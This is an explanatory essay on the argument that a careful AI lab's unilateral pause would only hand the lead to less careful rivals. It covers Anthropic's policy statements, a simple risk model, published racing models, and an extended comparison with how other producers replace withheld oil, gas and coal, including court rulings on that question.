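# The argument that a careful AI lab's pause only hands the lead to less careful rivals

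## What the argument claims and who makes it

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the work of building more capable ones, are called the frontier. The few companies that train these models are called frontier developers or frontier labs, and the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of the people who run these labs also say that AI could cause a catastrophe. When critics ask why they do not stop, a common reply is the replaceability argument, which holds that a careful lab's pause raises risk because less careful developers would take its place.

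The argument's clearest official form is a passage in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company rewrote as version 3 in February 2026. Anthropic writes that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went on training and releasing systems without strong protections, this "could result in a world that is less safe". The labs with the weakest safeguards would then set the pace for the field, and the responsible labs could no longer do safety research. The passage is a forecast, as Anthropic adds that the situation "has not yet arisen", though it looks likely enough to prepare for.

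The passage came with a change in how Anthropic judges risk. Anthropic had earlier committed to bringing the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It now considers the risk from all developers together, and it allows itself to argue from marginal risk, the risk a developer adds to what others already create. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both explicitly approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on such reasoning. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'.

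### Safety frameworks and pauses

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) dates from September 2023. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3, it explained that the original relied on if-then commitments: if a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Version 3 dropped the early RSP's pause commitment, which Futurism described as a promise to stop training and refuse release if Anthropic could not guarantee proper safeguards.

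A lab can pause by stopping training (the long computation that produces a new model), withholding finished models from customers, or stopping capability research (the experiments through which its staff learn how to make the next model stronger). A lab that only withholds releases can keep its technical position, while one that stops all this work loses ground for as long as rivals continue. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) means a halt to all frontier training runs, with or without a halt to smaller-scale capability research, and would let the company choose the exact boundary to suit its own teams.

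The dispute is over long pauses rather than short delays. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*, a report published on the Chinese technology site DoNews, Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. It is also trying out a 14-day wait before a new model may help build its successor. Neither step depends on a rival doing the same, so Anthropic's leaders evidently think a lab can accept losing some weeks.

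The argument applies only to a unilateral pause, in which one lab stops without waiting for others to agree. It doesn't apply to a pause by treaty or to a conditional pause, which ends or never begins unless others also slow down. The essayist Scott Alexander complained in *Open Thread 427* that the debate has mostly failed to get beyond "people falsely claiming that a pause has to be unilateral". One can believe the argument and still want a global pause. Anthropic took roughly that position in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from its in-house institute. The company expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

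### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. Replacement: if the careful lab pauses, others reach the same capabilities at about the same time. This takes away the pause's obvious benefit, which is more time before dangerous models exist.
2. Carelessness: the successors, meaning the developers that would take the lead, are less careful than the lab that paused. A pause that merely gained nothing now looks as if it might do harm.
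3. Leadership: which lab leads makes a large difference to the risk. Without this, a difference in care between two labs would have little effect on anyone else.
4. No response: the pause would not lead rivals or governments to slow down enough to make up the loss. A pause could otherwise work by example even if it bought no time directly.
5. Permission: if continuing lowers total risk, the lab is morally permitted to continue. This carries the argument from what would happen to what the lab may do.

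The first four premises imply that a unilateral pause raises total risk. With the fifth, they imply that the careful lab is permitted to keep building, but not that it has a duty to stay at the frontier. Such a duty would require a stronger moral claim.

People who make the argument often claim less than its full version. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in February 2026 that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" (reprinted by Futurism). In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic grants that one lab could pause immediately, but holds that this "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the missing wider deliberation. Both are claims that a lone pause achieves little. They assume that other labs would replace the one that paused and that nobody would respond to the pause, but they hardly depend on how careful the successors are.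 The claim in the RSP passage is stronger, that a pause makes the world worse, and it requires the premises about carelessness and leadership to be true as well.

Defenders give more than one reason why leadership should matter. The blogger Nicholas Decker argues that precautions such as closer monitoring during training take money and time, which a company can spare only if it has a lead over the trailing companies and some market power. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) contends that if the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and companies would turn to riskier strategies. (The start-up Mechanize sponsored the post; Decker promises that the views in it are independent.) Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stresses the leader's influence on other companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how he asks new recruits to tell the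 companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, after which those companies become much more interested in that practice. He thinks this works better for the leading company, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Four of the premises are matters of degree, so the argument still holds if any one of them is slightly wrong, but not if it is badly wrong. Suppose rivals needed two extra years to build what the careful lab would have built. That delay might well reduce risk more than replacing a careful leader with a careless one would increase it, in which case the pause would lower risk even if every other premise held. Or suppose the new leader proved just as careful. The change of leader would then make the world no less safe.

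In the forum thread *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a commenter argues that which lab leads matters little, whether AI safety is easy or hard. If making AI safe only takes a smart enough AI working on the problem, the new leader will solve it that way too, since it has no interest in losing control of its own systems. If the problem is really hard, it hardly matters which lab causes the disaster. This argument leaves out the middle case, where a solution exists but takes time and money that only some labs would spend. The case against pausing depends on being in that middle case. Amodei partly concedes this when he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

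The same commenter proposes testing the no-response premise by asking whether an effective global pause would become more or less likely if Anthropic stopped improving its models tomorrow. Even a modest increase in that likelihood could outweigh a lost lead, because a global pause delays every developer at once.

The permission premise is different because no evidence about rivals can settle it. Someone may accept the other premises and still hold that a company must not build something that might kill everyone, even if others would build it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz leans that way. Mowshowitz is not a deontologist (someone who judges acts by rules, whatever their results), but *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) calls building such a thing "deontologically evil".

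### One lab or a whole country, and against whom

The argument comes in three versions, which differ in who pauses and who takes over. Evidence for one may be worthless for another.

In the first, a single lab pauses and its domestic rivals move up. Kaplan makes this version of the argument. He told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The RSP passage also appears to make it, since it mentions other developers but no country. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, only partly fits here. In February 2026 Semafor reported that he and Amodei had both suggested that no one AI company could slow development without help from regulators. That is a claim about what a lone company can achieve, and it doesn't address whether trying would do harm.

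In the second version, one lab pauses and China gains. This requires an extra step that its defenders seldom explain. If Anthropic alone paused, other American labs would keep working, and a Chinese developer would have to overtake them too. This version holds only if the careful lab's absence substantially narrows the American lead, or if the other American labs are for some reason no obstacle.

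In the third, the United States as a whole pauses and China takes the lead. The extra step is unnecessary here because no American rival remains in the race. But the premise that the rival is less careful takes on a different meaning. Amodei's November 2026 essay rejects stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable", and the first reason he gives is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. That is chiefly a worry about what such a government would do with the technology, which is a separate issue from whether a Chinese lab would be laxer about accidents than an American one. A defender who claims both needs separate evidence for each.

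Amodei combined the versions in a post on X on 6 December 2026. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American AI industry should pause unilaterally, 杨 reports, but that he would support a truly global and verifiable pause. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that the condition is China's participation. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026), a Reuters report, Amodei called the chances of China joining "very low" but added that "we should try", and thought a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two for safety work. He considered a global slowdown more realistic, in which democracies would constrain China through security and export controls, and China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party. This last expectation is in tension with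 the argument, because the more reason Beijing has of its own to hold back, the less certain it is that China would quickly take advantage of an American pause.

Alexander rejects a duty to stop alone. His essay *Against SURA* ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), published in the autumn of 2026, set off weeks of replies. As Mowshowitz quotes him, he is attacking the view that safety-minded companies and countries must stop, and that safety-minded employees must resign, whether or not they expect the race to continue without them. He does not oppose all pauses. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reproduces a later reply in which his first preference is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies work out among themselves.

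### Two arguments that resemble it

In the sentence where he warns of authoritarian states, Amodei also argues against a pause because AI has great benefits and because he believes people can build it safely. Only the warning belongs to the replaceability argument. If every developer in the world stopped on the same day, none would have to fear being replaced, but the case from benefits would be as strong as before. The pseudonymous forum writer wolajacy (2026) makes that case without appealing to rivals in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, and argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk. Anyone persuaded by this should oppose a global pause too, but Alexander and Anthropic do not oppose one.

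The other related objection is that a pause would cost the lab too much money. The money matters to Anthropic, which floated its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, but a loss to shareholders does not by itself make anyone less safe. It bears on the replaceability argument only indirectly, if the lab could no longer pay for safety research or would lose its influence with governments.

A lab can have several of these reasons at once, and Anthropic's explanations vary. When Anthropic announced version 3 of the RSP, it cited the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that one company might be unable to build alone. The claim that a lone pause makes the world less safe is not among these reasons, but it appears in the policy itself.

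### Who rejects it

Opponents dispute different parts of the argument. Irving thinks it defeats only a crude kind of pause, and proposes one in which the lab moves its staff to safety and product work and resumes training if nobody else pauses. Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause probably won't happen, but expects reasonable calls for unilateral pauses to help on balance even if the race continues. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objects to the self-image behind the argument, which he summarizes in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) as "we are the good guys, and so we should accelerate". Ben Pace finds the position morally distasteful and disputes the analogies Alexander uses to defend backing the lesser of two evils. A commenter in *When AI builds itself Anthropic Institute linkpost* questions the premise that rivals are less careful, asking "Which less cautious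 actors, Anthropic?"

The Internet Governance Project, a research group, disagrees with nearly everyone else here. In *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), it holds that a moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to comply, and that some do not want to. This supports the replacement premise. But the group also disputes that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If it is right, much of the danger that a careful lab is supposed to reduce by staying in the lead does not exist.

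## How to work out whether a pause raises or lowers risk

The effect of an act, or its counterfactual impact, is the difference between the world with it and the world without it. Suppose a bakery that sells 100 loaves a day closes, and its customers buy 70 of those loaves from other bakeries in town. The closure cuts the town's bread supply by 30 loaves a day. The replacement rate, which is the share of a supplier's withdrawn output that other suppliers replace, is 70%. The closure reduces supply by much less than the bakery's own sales, but any replacement rate below 100% still leaves the town with less bread.

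Rivals can also partially replace a paused lab, in which case the pause mostly affects when a dangerous model is built. If the careful lab would have built one in January and its closest rival in April, pausing delays the model by three months and means the rival builds it instead. But the careful lab might not have been first anyway, so comparing the pause with a world in which it wins overstates what it gives up, which is only a chance of winning.

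### A model with five numbers

A small model keeps these chances apart. It needs five numbers:

- *p* is the chance that the careful lab is first to a dangerous capability if it continues.
- *c* is the chance of catastrophe if the careful lab is first.
- *o* is the chance of catastrophe if a rival is first.
- *s* is the chance that the pause brings a general slowdown.
- *g* is the chance of catastrophe under that slowdown.

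If the lab continues, the risk is *pc* + (1 − *p*)*o*. If it pauses, either a rival gets there first or everybody slows down, so the risk is (1 − *s*)*o* + *sg*.

The replacement premise is built into the second formula, which transfers the lab's whole chance of being first to its rivals and counts no benefit from any delay. *p* then measures how much there is to replace. The premises about carelessness and leadership together set the gap between *o* and *c*, which closes if rivals are just as careful or if care makes little difference to the outcome. The no-response premise means that *s* is very small or that *g* is hardly better than *o*. The permission premise has no number because it concerns what the lab may do after the calculation.

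Suppose, using invented numbers, that *p* = 0.5, *c* = 10%, *o* = 20% and *g* = 5%. Continuing then carries a risk of 15%. A pause that nobody follows carries a risk of 20%, which is only 5 percentage points higher because a rival would have been first half the time anyway. A pause that everybody follows carries a risk of 5%, which is 15 points lower than if nobody follows. Pausing therefore lowers the risk if *s*, the chance of a general slowdown, is above 5/15, or one third.

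In general, the break-even value of *s* is *p*(*o* − *c*)/(*o* − *g*), where *p* is the careful lab's chance of being first. The fraction (*o* − *c*)/(*o* − *g*) is the reduction in risk from the careful lab being first, divided by the reduction from a general slowdown. In this example it is two thirds. If all three risks rise by the same factor, the break-even value doesn't change, so two people can disagree widely about how dangerous AI is and still agree about the pause.

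| Invented numbers | Risk if the lab continues | Risk if it pauses and nobody follows | Break-even chance of a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.5, *c* = 10%, *o* = 20%, *g* = 5% | 15% | 20% | 33% |
| Same, but rivals are more careful (*o* = 15%) | 12.5% | 15% | 25% |
| Same, but the careful lab is safer (*c* = 5%) | 12.5% | 20% | 50% |
| Same, but the careful lab is less likely to be first (*p* = 0.2) | 18% | 20% | 13% |
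| Same, but a slowdown helps less (*g* = 10%) | 15% | 20% | 50% |

A lab in the middle of the pack, as in the row with *p* = 0.2, can't easily argue that the world depends on its staying in the race, because it probably wasn't going to win. The argument is much stronger for a clear leader, but a clear leader is also the lab that could most easily stop for a while and start again.

That matters for the kind of pause Irving defends, which ends if nobody else stops. Suppose a short conditional pause lowers *p* only from 0.5 to 0.4. The risk is then 16% if nobody follows, one percentage point higher than if the lab continues, and still 5% if everybody follows. Such a pause breaks even when *s*, the chance of moving everyone else, is 1/11, or about 9%, compared with one in three for an open-ended pause. This result depends heavily on the lab regaining most of its position. If the short pause cut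 *p* to 0.2, the break-even would be about 23%.

### What the model leaves out

The model holds *o* fixed, although the pause may change it. Rivals who no longer fear losing to the leader may take longer over testing. If *o* falls from 20% to 18% after the pause, the break-even chance of a slowdown drops from a third to about 23%, and if *o* falls to 15%, the pause breaks even without any slowdown. Decker expects rivals to take more risks instead. If *o* rises to 22%, the break-even chance becomes about 41%. The required chance of a slowdown therefore nearly doubles as *o* goes from 18% to 22%, and nobody can measure *o* to within two points.

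The calculation also leaves out the possibility that continuing speeds everyone up. Rivals learn from the leader's published methods, train their own models on its models' answers (distillation) and sometimes steal from it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from a group of AI forecasters, includes the argument that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill or steal. If this speed-up adds one percentage point to both *c* and *o* when the careful lab continues, the risk from continuing is 16% instead of 15%, and the break-even falls to about 27%.

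Delay also has value in itself, which the model leaves out. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), writing in a personal capacity while employed at Anthropic, argues that safety research takes time, even if AIs come to do most of it. But delay isn't automatically safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) separates state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, from step hazard, the danger of training a stronger one. A pause stops step hazard, which builds up with each gain in capability, but state hazard keeps building up every month. Waiting therefore lowers risk only if researchers learn to reduce the danger faster than the extra months add to it, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

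A general slowdown could cause its own problems, which would raise *g*. Carlsmith worries most that international restraint would concentrate power or cede ground to authoritarian states. A slowdown might also provoke a political backlash, or let unused progress build up and then arrive all at once, before the world has adapted to it. For readers who take these problems seriously, the last row of the table raises *g* to 10%, which lifts the break-even to one half.

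### Published models

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) contains the closest published counterpart to this calculation. It models three labs racing through a takeoff period, from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for capability research. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. For illustration, Gan assumes that with half of all computing power going to capability research, the period lasts 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75% of the time. Gan then fits the strength of the competition to match these figures.

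If one lab then cuts its capability research almost to nothing, its rivals cut theirs from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Applying the same limit to all three labs would lower the risk to 6%. A unilateral pause here achieves only 27% of the risk reduction of a shared one, but it is clearly better than no pause.

Most of that fall comes from having one lab fewer adding danger. By the paper's hazard formula, the risk would be about 61% even if the rivals had not slowed at all. In the five-number model, only the first lab to arrive matters, so a lab dropping out does not in itself remove any danger. The two models differ on where a catastrophe would start. If any frontier lab could lose control of its system, a pause removes the danger the paused lab would have added, even if rivals replace its products.

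Gan also assumes that all the labs are equally careful, which leaves out the argument's premise that the rivals are less careful. If the lab that pauses is the careful one, its pause removes less danger, so the benefit is smaller. Even then, on this way of adding up danger, the pause would raise total risk only if the rivals sped up, which they might. With three labs, rivals slow down in response to a small cut only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps without winning it. Below that threshold they speed up, and the baseline numbers are exactly at the threshold.

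In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when profit-seeking firms would hold back voluntarily. In their model, two firms choose their speed from moment to moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the danger is low, the only stable outcome is a race. When it is moderate, both racing and restraint are stable, and when it is high, only restraint is. On this account, *s* depends on how dangerous the rivals think the technology is. A careful lab could raise *s* if its pause or its evidence convinced them of the danger.

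In the restrained outcome, the trailing firm always races until it catches up while the leader waits, and both stop once they are level, provided they haven't gone too far beyond what is safe. A leader that paused and then saw its rival keep racing for six months might conclude that nobody else was going to pause, even though cooperation begins this way in this model. Secrecy makes this outcome harder to sustain, because a firm that hides its strongest systems can build a larger lead before the other firm can respond.

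A pause by one side looks much better when that side starts with a lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, with a follower that is six months behind and learns about safety half as fast. If both race, the risk is 80%. If the leader halts capability work for twelve months and puts the effort into safety research, the risk falls to 29%, compared with 27% if both countries pause together. In this model, the lone pause reduces risk nearly as much as a joint one, even though the follower is less careful and doesn't slow down.

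The twelve-month pause works because the follower needs that long to catch up. Early on, the follower gets about 81% of its progress from the leader, and that help shrinks as the gap closes. The 81% is inferred from the assumed lag and catch-up time, not measured. The leader restarts just in time to finish first, and knows more about safety than it would have without the pause. If the leader instead spends the year serving customers and does no safety research, the risk is 71% and it loses its lead.

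In the five-number model, this kind of pause lowers *c*, the careful lab's own risk, which was fixed in the earlier arithmetic. Suppose the short conditional pause that cut *p* to 0.4 also cut *c* from 10% to 7%. If no rival followed, the total risk would be 14.8%, slightly lower than if the lab had never paused.

Two of Gan's results are reasons not to read too much into the 29%. First, the model assumes that the danger ends everywhere once the first country finishes. If the follower's systems stay dangerous afterwards, the same pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. Second, some forms of restraint increase the risk. A monthly limit on the leader's own risk makes its own systems safer but raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader late, when systems are most dangerous and the follower can catch up. This matches the replaceability argument's conclusion, but only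 for a badly timed slowdown, not for pauses in general. A single lab with rivals weeks behind it would have far less room to pause than the leading country in the model.

### Which numbers anyone knows

Of the five numbers, *p* is the easiest to estimate, because outsiders can compare the models that labs release, though not the ones they hold back. Estimates of the three risks rest on judgment. The AI Futures Project, "for the sake of example", puts the chance of an AI takeover at 75% if American companies go at full speed. It lowers that to about 40% if the government caps each company's risk while the country stays ahead of China. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt's (2025) estimates range from 7%, with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, to 75%, with almost no safety effort.

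Those extremes can serve as rough values for *g* and *o*. With *p* still at one half, the break-even would stay at one third only if the careful lab held its own risk to about 30%. If it could manage only 50%, the break-even would fall to about 18%. So even very pessimistic forecasts are little help in deciding whether a pause raises or lowers risk without an estimate of how much safer the careful lab would be than its rivals. Making that estimate requires comparing labs under conditions none of them has yet faced.

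We know less about *s* than about the other numbers. No frontier lab has tried a long pause on its own, so there is no record of how rivals or governments respond to one. Someone who accepts everything else in the first row of the table should oppose an open-ended pause if they put *s* at 25% and support it if they put *s* at 40%.

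## How much withheld oil, gas and coal other producers replace

One assumption of the five-number model was that rivals fully replace a paused lab. People who defend new oil fields and coal mines often make a similar claim, that if one company leaves the fuel in the ground, another will produce it. Economists have estimated how much of the withheld fuel other producers replace, and several courts have ruled on the claim.

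### How the price decides what others replace

When a country stops pumping some of its oil, the world has less oil for sale, so the price rises. The higher price leads other producers to pump more and some consumers to use less, perhaps by driving less or buying a more efficient car. The price stops rising once the extra supply and the saved consumption together equal the missing oil, so other producers replace only part of it.

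How large a part depends on who reacts more strongly to the price, which economists measure with elasticities. The supply elasticity *S* is the percentage by which producers raise their output when the price rises by 1%. The demand elasticity *D* is the percentage by which consumers cut their use. If someone withholds *q*% of world supply and the price rises by *x*%, other producers add *Sx*% and consumers give up *Dx*%. These two amounts must add up to *q*, so *x* = *q*/(*S* + *D*). For each barrel withheld, then:

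- other producers replace *S*/(*S* + *D*) of a barrel, which is the replacement rate (economists call it leakage);
- world consumption falls by *D*/(*S* + *D*) of a barrel.

Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, averaged nine published estimates of *S* to get 0.42 and 21 of *D* to get 0.33. With these values, withholding one million barrels a day from a world market of 100 million would raise the price by about 1.3%. Other producers would add 560,000 barrels a day and consumers would use 440,000 fewer, so the replacement rate is 56%.

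The rate reaches 100% only if consumers ignore the price completely, or if producers can supply any amount at today's price. Prest and colleagues consider both implausible. Drivers can switch to electric cars, and if supply were that flexible, changes in demand would never move the oil price. The rate is zero if no other producer can raise output. The calculation also needs long-run elasticities, since neither drillers nor drivers can change much within a few months.

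### The estimates

Keystone XL was a proposed pipeline for oil from the Canadian oil sands. The US State Department estimated that it would add between 1 and 27 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, measured as carbon dioxide, but left out the effect on the world oil price. Erickson and Lazarus (2014) included that effect, using a simple economic model, in *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets*. In an interview (Davis 2014, *Keystone XL, global oil supplies, and climate implications of fossil fuel infrastructure*), they explain that each extra barrel would raise world consumption by about 0.6 barrels. The other 0.4 would displace oil from elsewhere, a replacement rate of 40%. Including the price effect raised the top of the range to 110 million tonnes a year.

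The bottom of their range stayed near zero because the pipeline might not have increased oil sands production at all, for instance if companies could have shipped the same oil by rail. An estimate of how others respond to a decision is useful only if the decision changes the decider's own output, which is a separate question.

Norway produces around 2% of the world's oil. Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues (2014), in *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country*, simulated a cut in its production. They set both elasticities at 0.5, which by the formula should give a replacement rate of about 50%. The simulated rate is 51% if the oil cartel OPEC behaves like any other seller, and only slightly higher, at 55%, if it chooses its output to maximize its own income. Some consumers also switch from oil to coal and gas, which cancels another 9 or 10% of the benefit. After small corrections for emissions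 from extraction, each tonne of carbon dioxide that Norway avoids by leaving oil in the ground lowers world emissions by 0.35 to 0.38 tonnes.

Despite this replacement, Fæhn and colleagues conclude that if Norway wants to reduce world emissions by a given amount at the lowest cost, about two thirds of the reduction should come from producing less oil and a third from using less. Some Norwegian fields earn so little that giving them up is cheap, even after other producers have replaced half the oil.

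The American estimates concern oil and gas on federal land. Prest (2022) modelled a ban on new leases in *Supply-Side Reforms to Oil and Gas Production on Federal Lands*. After allowing for replacement, the ban would cut emissions by about a quarter of what the government had originally projected for the Clean Power Plan, a set of limits on power-station emissions. It would also cost $5 billion a year in royalties. Prest (2021) told Congress that the effect would be slow because companies could keep using their existing leases for more than a decade. Meanwhile, output would rise on state and private land and abroad.

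A later issue brief from Resources for the Future, *How Much Would Expanding Federal Oil and Gas Leasing Increase Global Carbon Emissions?*, covers the opposite policy, expanding leasing to about twice the expected rate. It uses a replacement rate of 57%, taken from simulations in which Prest and colleagues drew repeatedly from the published elasticities. At that rate, the expansion would add 1.2 billion tonnes of emissions by 2050. The 95% range for the replacement rate is about 36% to 79%, and the added emissions fall from 1.7 billion tonnes at the low end to 0.6 billion at the high end.

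All of these replacement rates come from models of supply and demand rather than from observation. Prest and colleagues point out that if a well in New Mexico closes, nobody can trace which producer elsewhere pumped more because of it. The models take their elasticities from the same kind of studies, so the agreement between their estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. Lazarus and Erickson (2014), replying to a critic of their Keystone paper, acknowledged "deep uncertainties" in assessing these market effects. The finding that replacement is incomplete is much safer than any particular percentage, because it requires only that consumers respond to price and that producers cannot expand without limit.

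### When the replacement is dirtier

The replaceability argument about AI adds that the labs that replace a careful one are less careful. Replacement oil can likewise be worse, because some kinds of oil cause more emissions per barrel than others. Withholding a barrel avoids its emissions, but other producers replace part of it, and their oil causes emissions too. Withholding oil therefore raises total emissions only if the ratio of the replacement oil's emissions per barrel to the withheld oil's is greater than 1 divided by the replacement rate. At a replacement rate of 57%, replacement oil would have to cause more than about 1.75 times as many emissions per barrel.

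Replacement oil is rarely dirty enough to cancel the emissions saved by withholding other oil. Prest and colleagues estimate that an average barrel emits 520 kilograms from well to exhaust pipe. European oil averages 480 kilograms and Canadian oil sands 650. Even if oil sands alone replaced European oil, each replacement barrel would emit only 1.35 times as much. This helps explain why withholding oil lowered emissions in nearly 99% of their 1.53 million simulations.

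The producer's own conduct matters little here because about three quarters of the emissions come from end use, mostly burning the fuel. Fæhn and colleagues assume that extracting 1,000 tonnes of oil causes 90 tonnes of emissions in Norway and 300 tonnes for the marginal oil from other producers outside OPEC. But burning that oil releases about 3,070 tonnes of carbon dioxide, regardless of who extracted it. Norway could therefore be a far cleaner producer than those that replace it and still help the climate by producing less.

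### Full replacement in court

Courts have considered the claim mostly in disputes over environmental impact assessments, the studies an authority must consider before approving a large project. The Tenth Circuit's *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017) concerned four coal leases in Wyoming that would extend the life of two mines. Those mines supplied about a fifth of American coal. The Bureau, which manages federal land, had reasoned that refusing the leases would not reduce emissions because other mines would supply the same coal.

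The Tenth Circuit federal appeals court called this assumption irrational and "contrary to basic supply and demand principles", and found nothing in the Bureau's record to support it. The Bureau had not shown that other mines could easily supply another 230 million tons a year, or do so at a comparable price, and had itself written that replacement coal would cost more. A government forecast that the Bureau relied on included a scenario in which coal cost 52% more and Americans burned 16% less of it.

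The Bureau had also argued that demand for electricity was growing. That doesn't support its claim, because a growing market can still be smaller than it would have been at a lower price. It is easy to make the same mistake about AI. Fast-growing demand guarantees that rivals will have customers, but it doesn't show how much more they will build because one lab has stopped. The judges ordered the Bureau to revise its analysis but left the leases in force.

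In *R (on the application of Sarah Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024), the UK Supreme Court held by three votes to two that Surrey had acted unlawfully in approving an oil project without considering the emissions from burning the oil. Lord Leggatt, writing for the majority, rejected the idea that leaving oil in the ground in one place causes an equal increase in production elsewhere. He cited a United Nations report that each undeveloped barrel reduces consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels in the long run, which implies that other producers replace 40 to 80% of the withheld oil. *A duty to assess an oil project's downstream greenhouse gas emissions* (Mayer and Slowik, 2025), a case note, reverses the range and gives a replacement rate of 20 to 60%. The report's figure also comes from elasticity studies, so the judgment adds legal authority to the economists' estimates but no new evidence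 for them.

In *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* (2019), the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales upheld the refusal of a new coal mine. Mayer and Slowik list it among the judgments that rejected the argument that other producers would fully replace the withheld fuel. But *Wrong place, wrong time* (Floro and Brown, 2019) explains that, besides the mine's contribution to climate change, the judge objected to its effects on the Gloucester Valley, including its visual and social impacts. Another mine overseas would not have caused those local effects.

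Some courts have accepted that other producers would replace withheld fuel. In 2012 the Queensland Land Court held that stopping an Xstrata coal mine would not affect world demand, and assumed that another source would meet it. Mayer and Slowik cite later judgments from New Zealand (2013) and Australia (2023) as taking a similar view, and report that a Scottish court in 2021 appeared to accept that oil from the Vorlich field would not increase oil use. The Queensland court departed from this reasoning in 2022, in a case about a mine whose coal would have released 1.58 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

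A narrower version of the claim succeeded in the Netherlands. In *Milieudefensie v. Shell*, a district court in The Hague ordered Shell in 2021 to cut its net emissions by 45% by 2030, including those from the fuel it sells. It held that Shell would not be excused even if competitors took its place. The appeal court lifted the order in November 2024, partly because it reasoned that Shell could comply by no longer reselling other companies' fuel, and that other traders would then take over those sales without any fall in emissions. This is consistent with the economics, since a reseller adds no oil to the world's supply and competitors can take over its sales at almost no extra cost. The supply elasticity for reselling is therefore close to infinite. The court's argument would be much weaker against an order to extract less.

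Other recent rulings have dealt with the emissions from burning fuel without settling how much of the fuel other producers would replace. After the *Finch* judgment, the English High Court quashed the planning permission for the Whitehaven coal mine because its assessment had left out these emissions. A Norwegian court had found three petroleum licences invalid largely for the same omission, according to Verfassungsblog's *Downstream Emissions as Climate Impacts*. Such rulings mostly require authorities to count the harm before they decide, but don't forbid it. The developers in *Finch* announced that they would go ahead but keep production below the level that requires an assessment.

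### How far the comparison carries over to AI

The price mechanism has a clear counterpart in AI. If a careful lab withdrew its models, many of its customers would go to rivals, who could spend the extra revenue on computing power. Other customers would find the remaining models too expensive or not good enough, and would do without. Rivals would therefore replace part of the lab's business, as other producers replace part of Norway's oil. The distinction between extracting and reselling also applies, because a company that only resells access to another company's model is far easier to replace than one that trains the best model. An owner who sells an oil field to a less careful company instead of closing it has not withheld any oil.

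But sales are a poor measure of the danger from AI. Climate damage rises with the number of barrels burned, so if other producers replace 57% of the withheld oil, 43% of the benefit remains. An AI catastrophe might need only one sufficiently dangerous AI model, which a rival might have built anyway. The five-number model counts that rival's output as replacement because the rival is now first, whereas an oil model would not count output that a competitor had planned all along. The pause gains a delay, and no elasticity can measure the value of that delay.

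Differences between producers may also matter far more in AI than in oil. Suppose that harm adds up across labs as it does across barrels, and that rivals cause twice as much harm for the same amount of development. A pause would then raise total harm if rivals replaced more than 50% of the lost development, a threshold that oil's 57% replacement rate exceeds. The fossil fuel evidence therefore counts strongly against the modest version of the argument, that a lone pause achieves nothing, but it is compatible with the stronger version, that a pause does harm. The stronger version still needs evidence that rivals are much less careful.

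The comparison fails in the other direction because AI labs learn from each other's models. Oil is a fairly uniform good with a world price, and producing a barrel in Norway doesn't help anyone in Texas learn to drill. When a lab releases a new frontier model, rivals learn what is possible and can distill the model. If the careful lab stops, rivals gain its customers but lose this help. The formula can never give a replacement rate below zero, because it assumes that a higher price only leads other producers to produce more. In AI the rate could be negative. If rivals depend heavily enough on the leader, its pause would slow them down, and total progress would fall by more than the leader's own contribution.

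## Who takes over when an arms supplier or an investor withdraws

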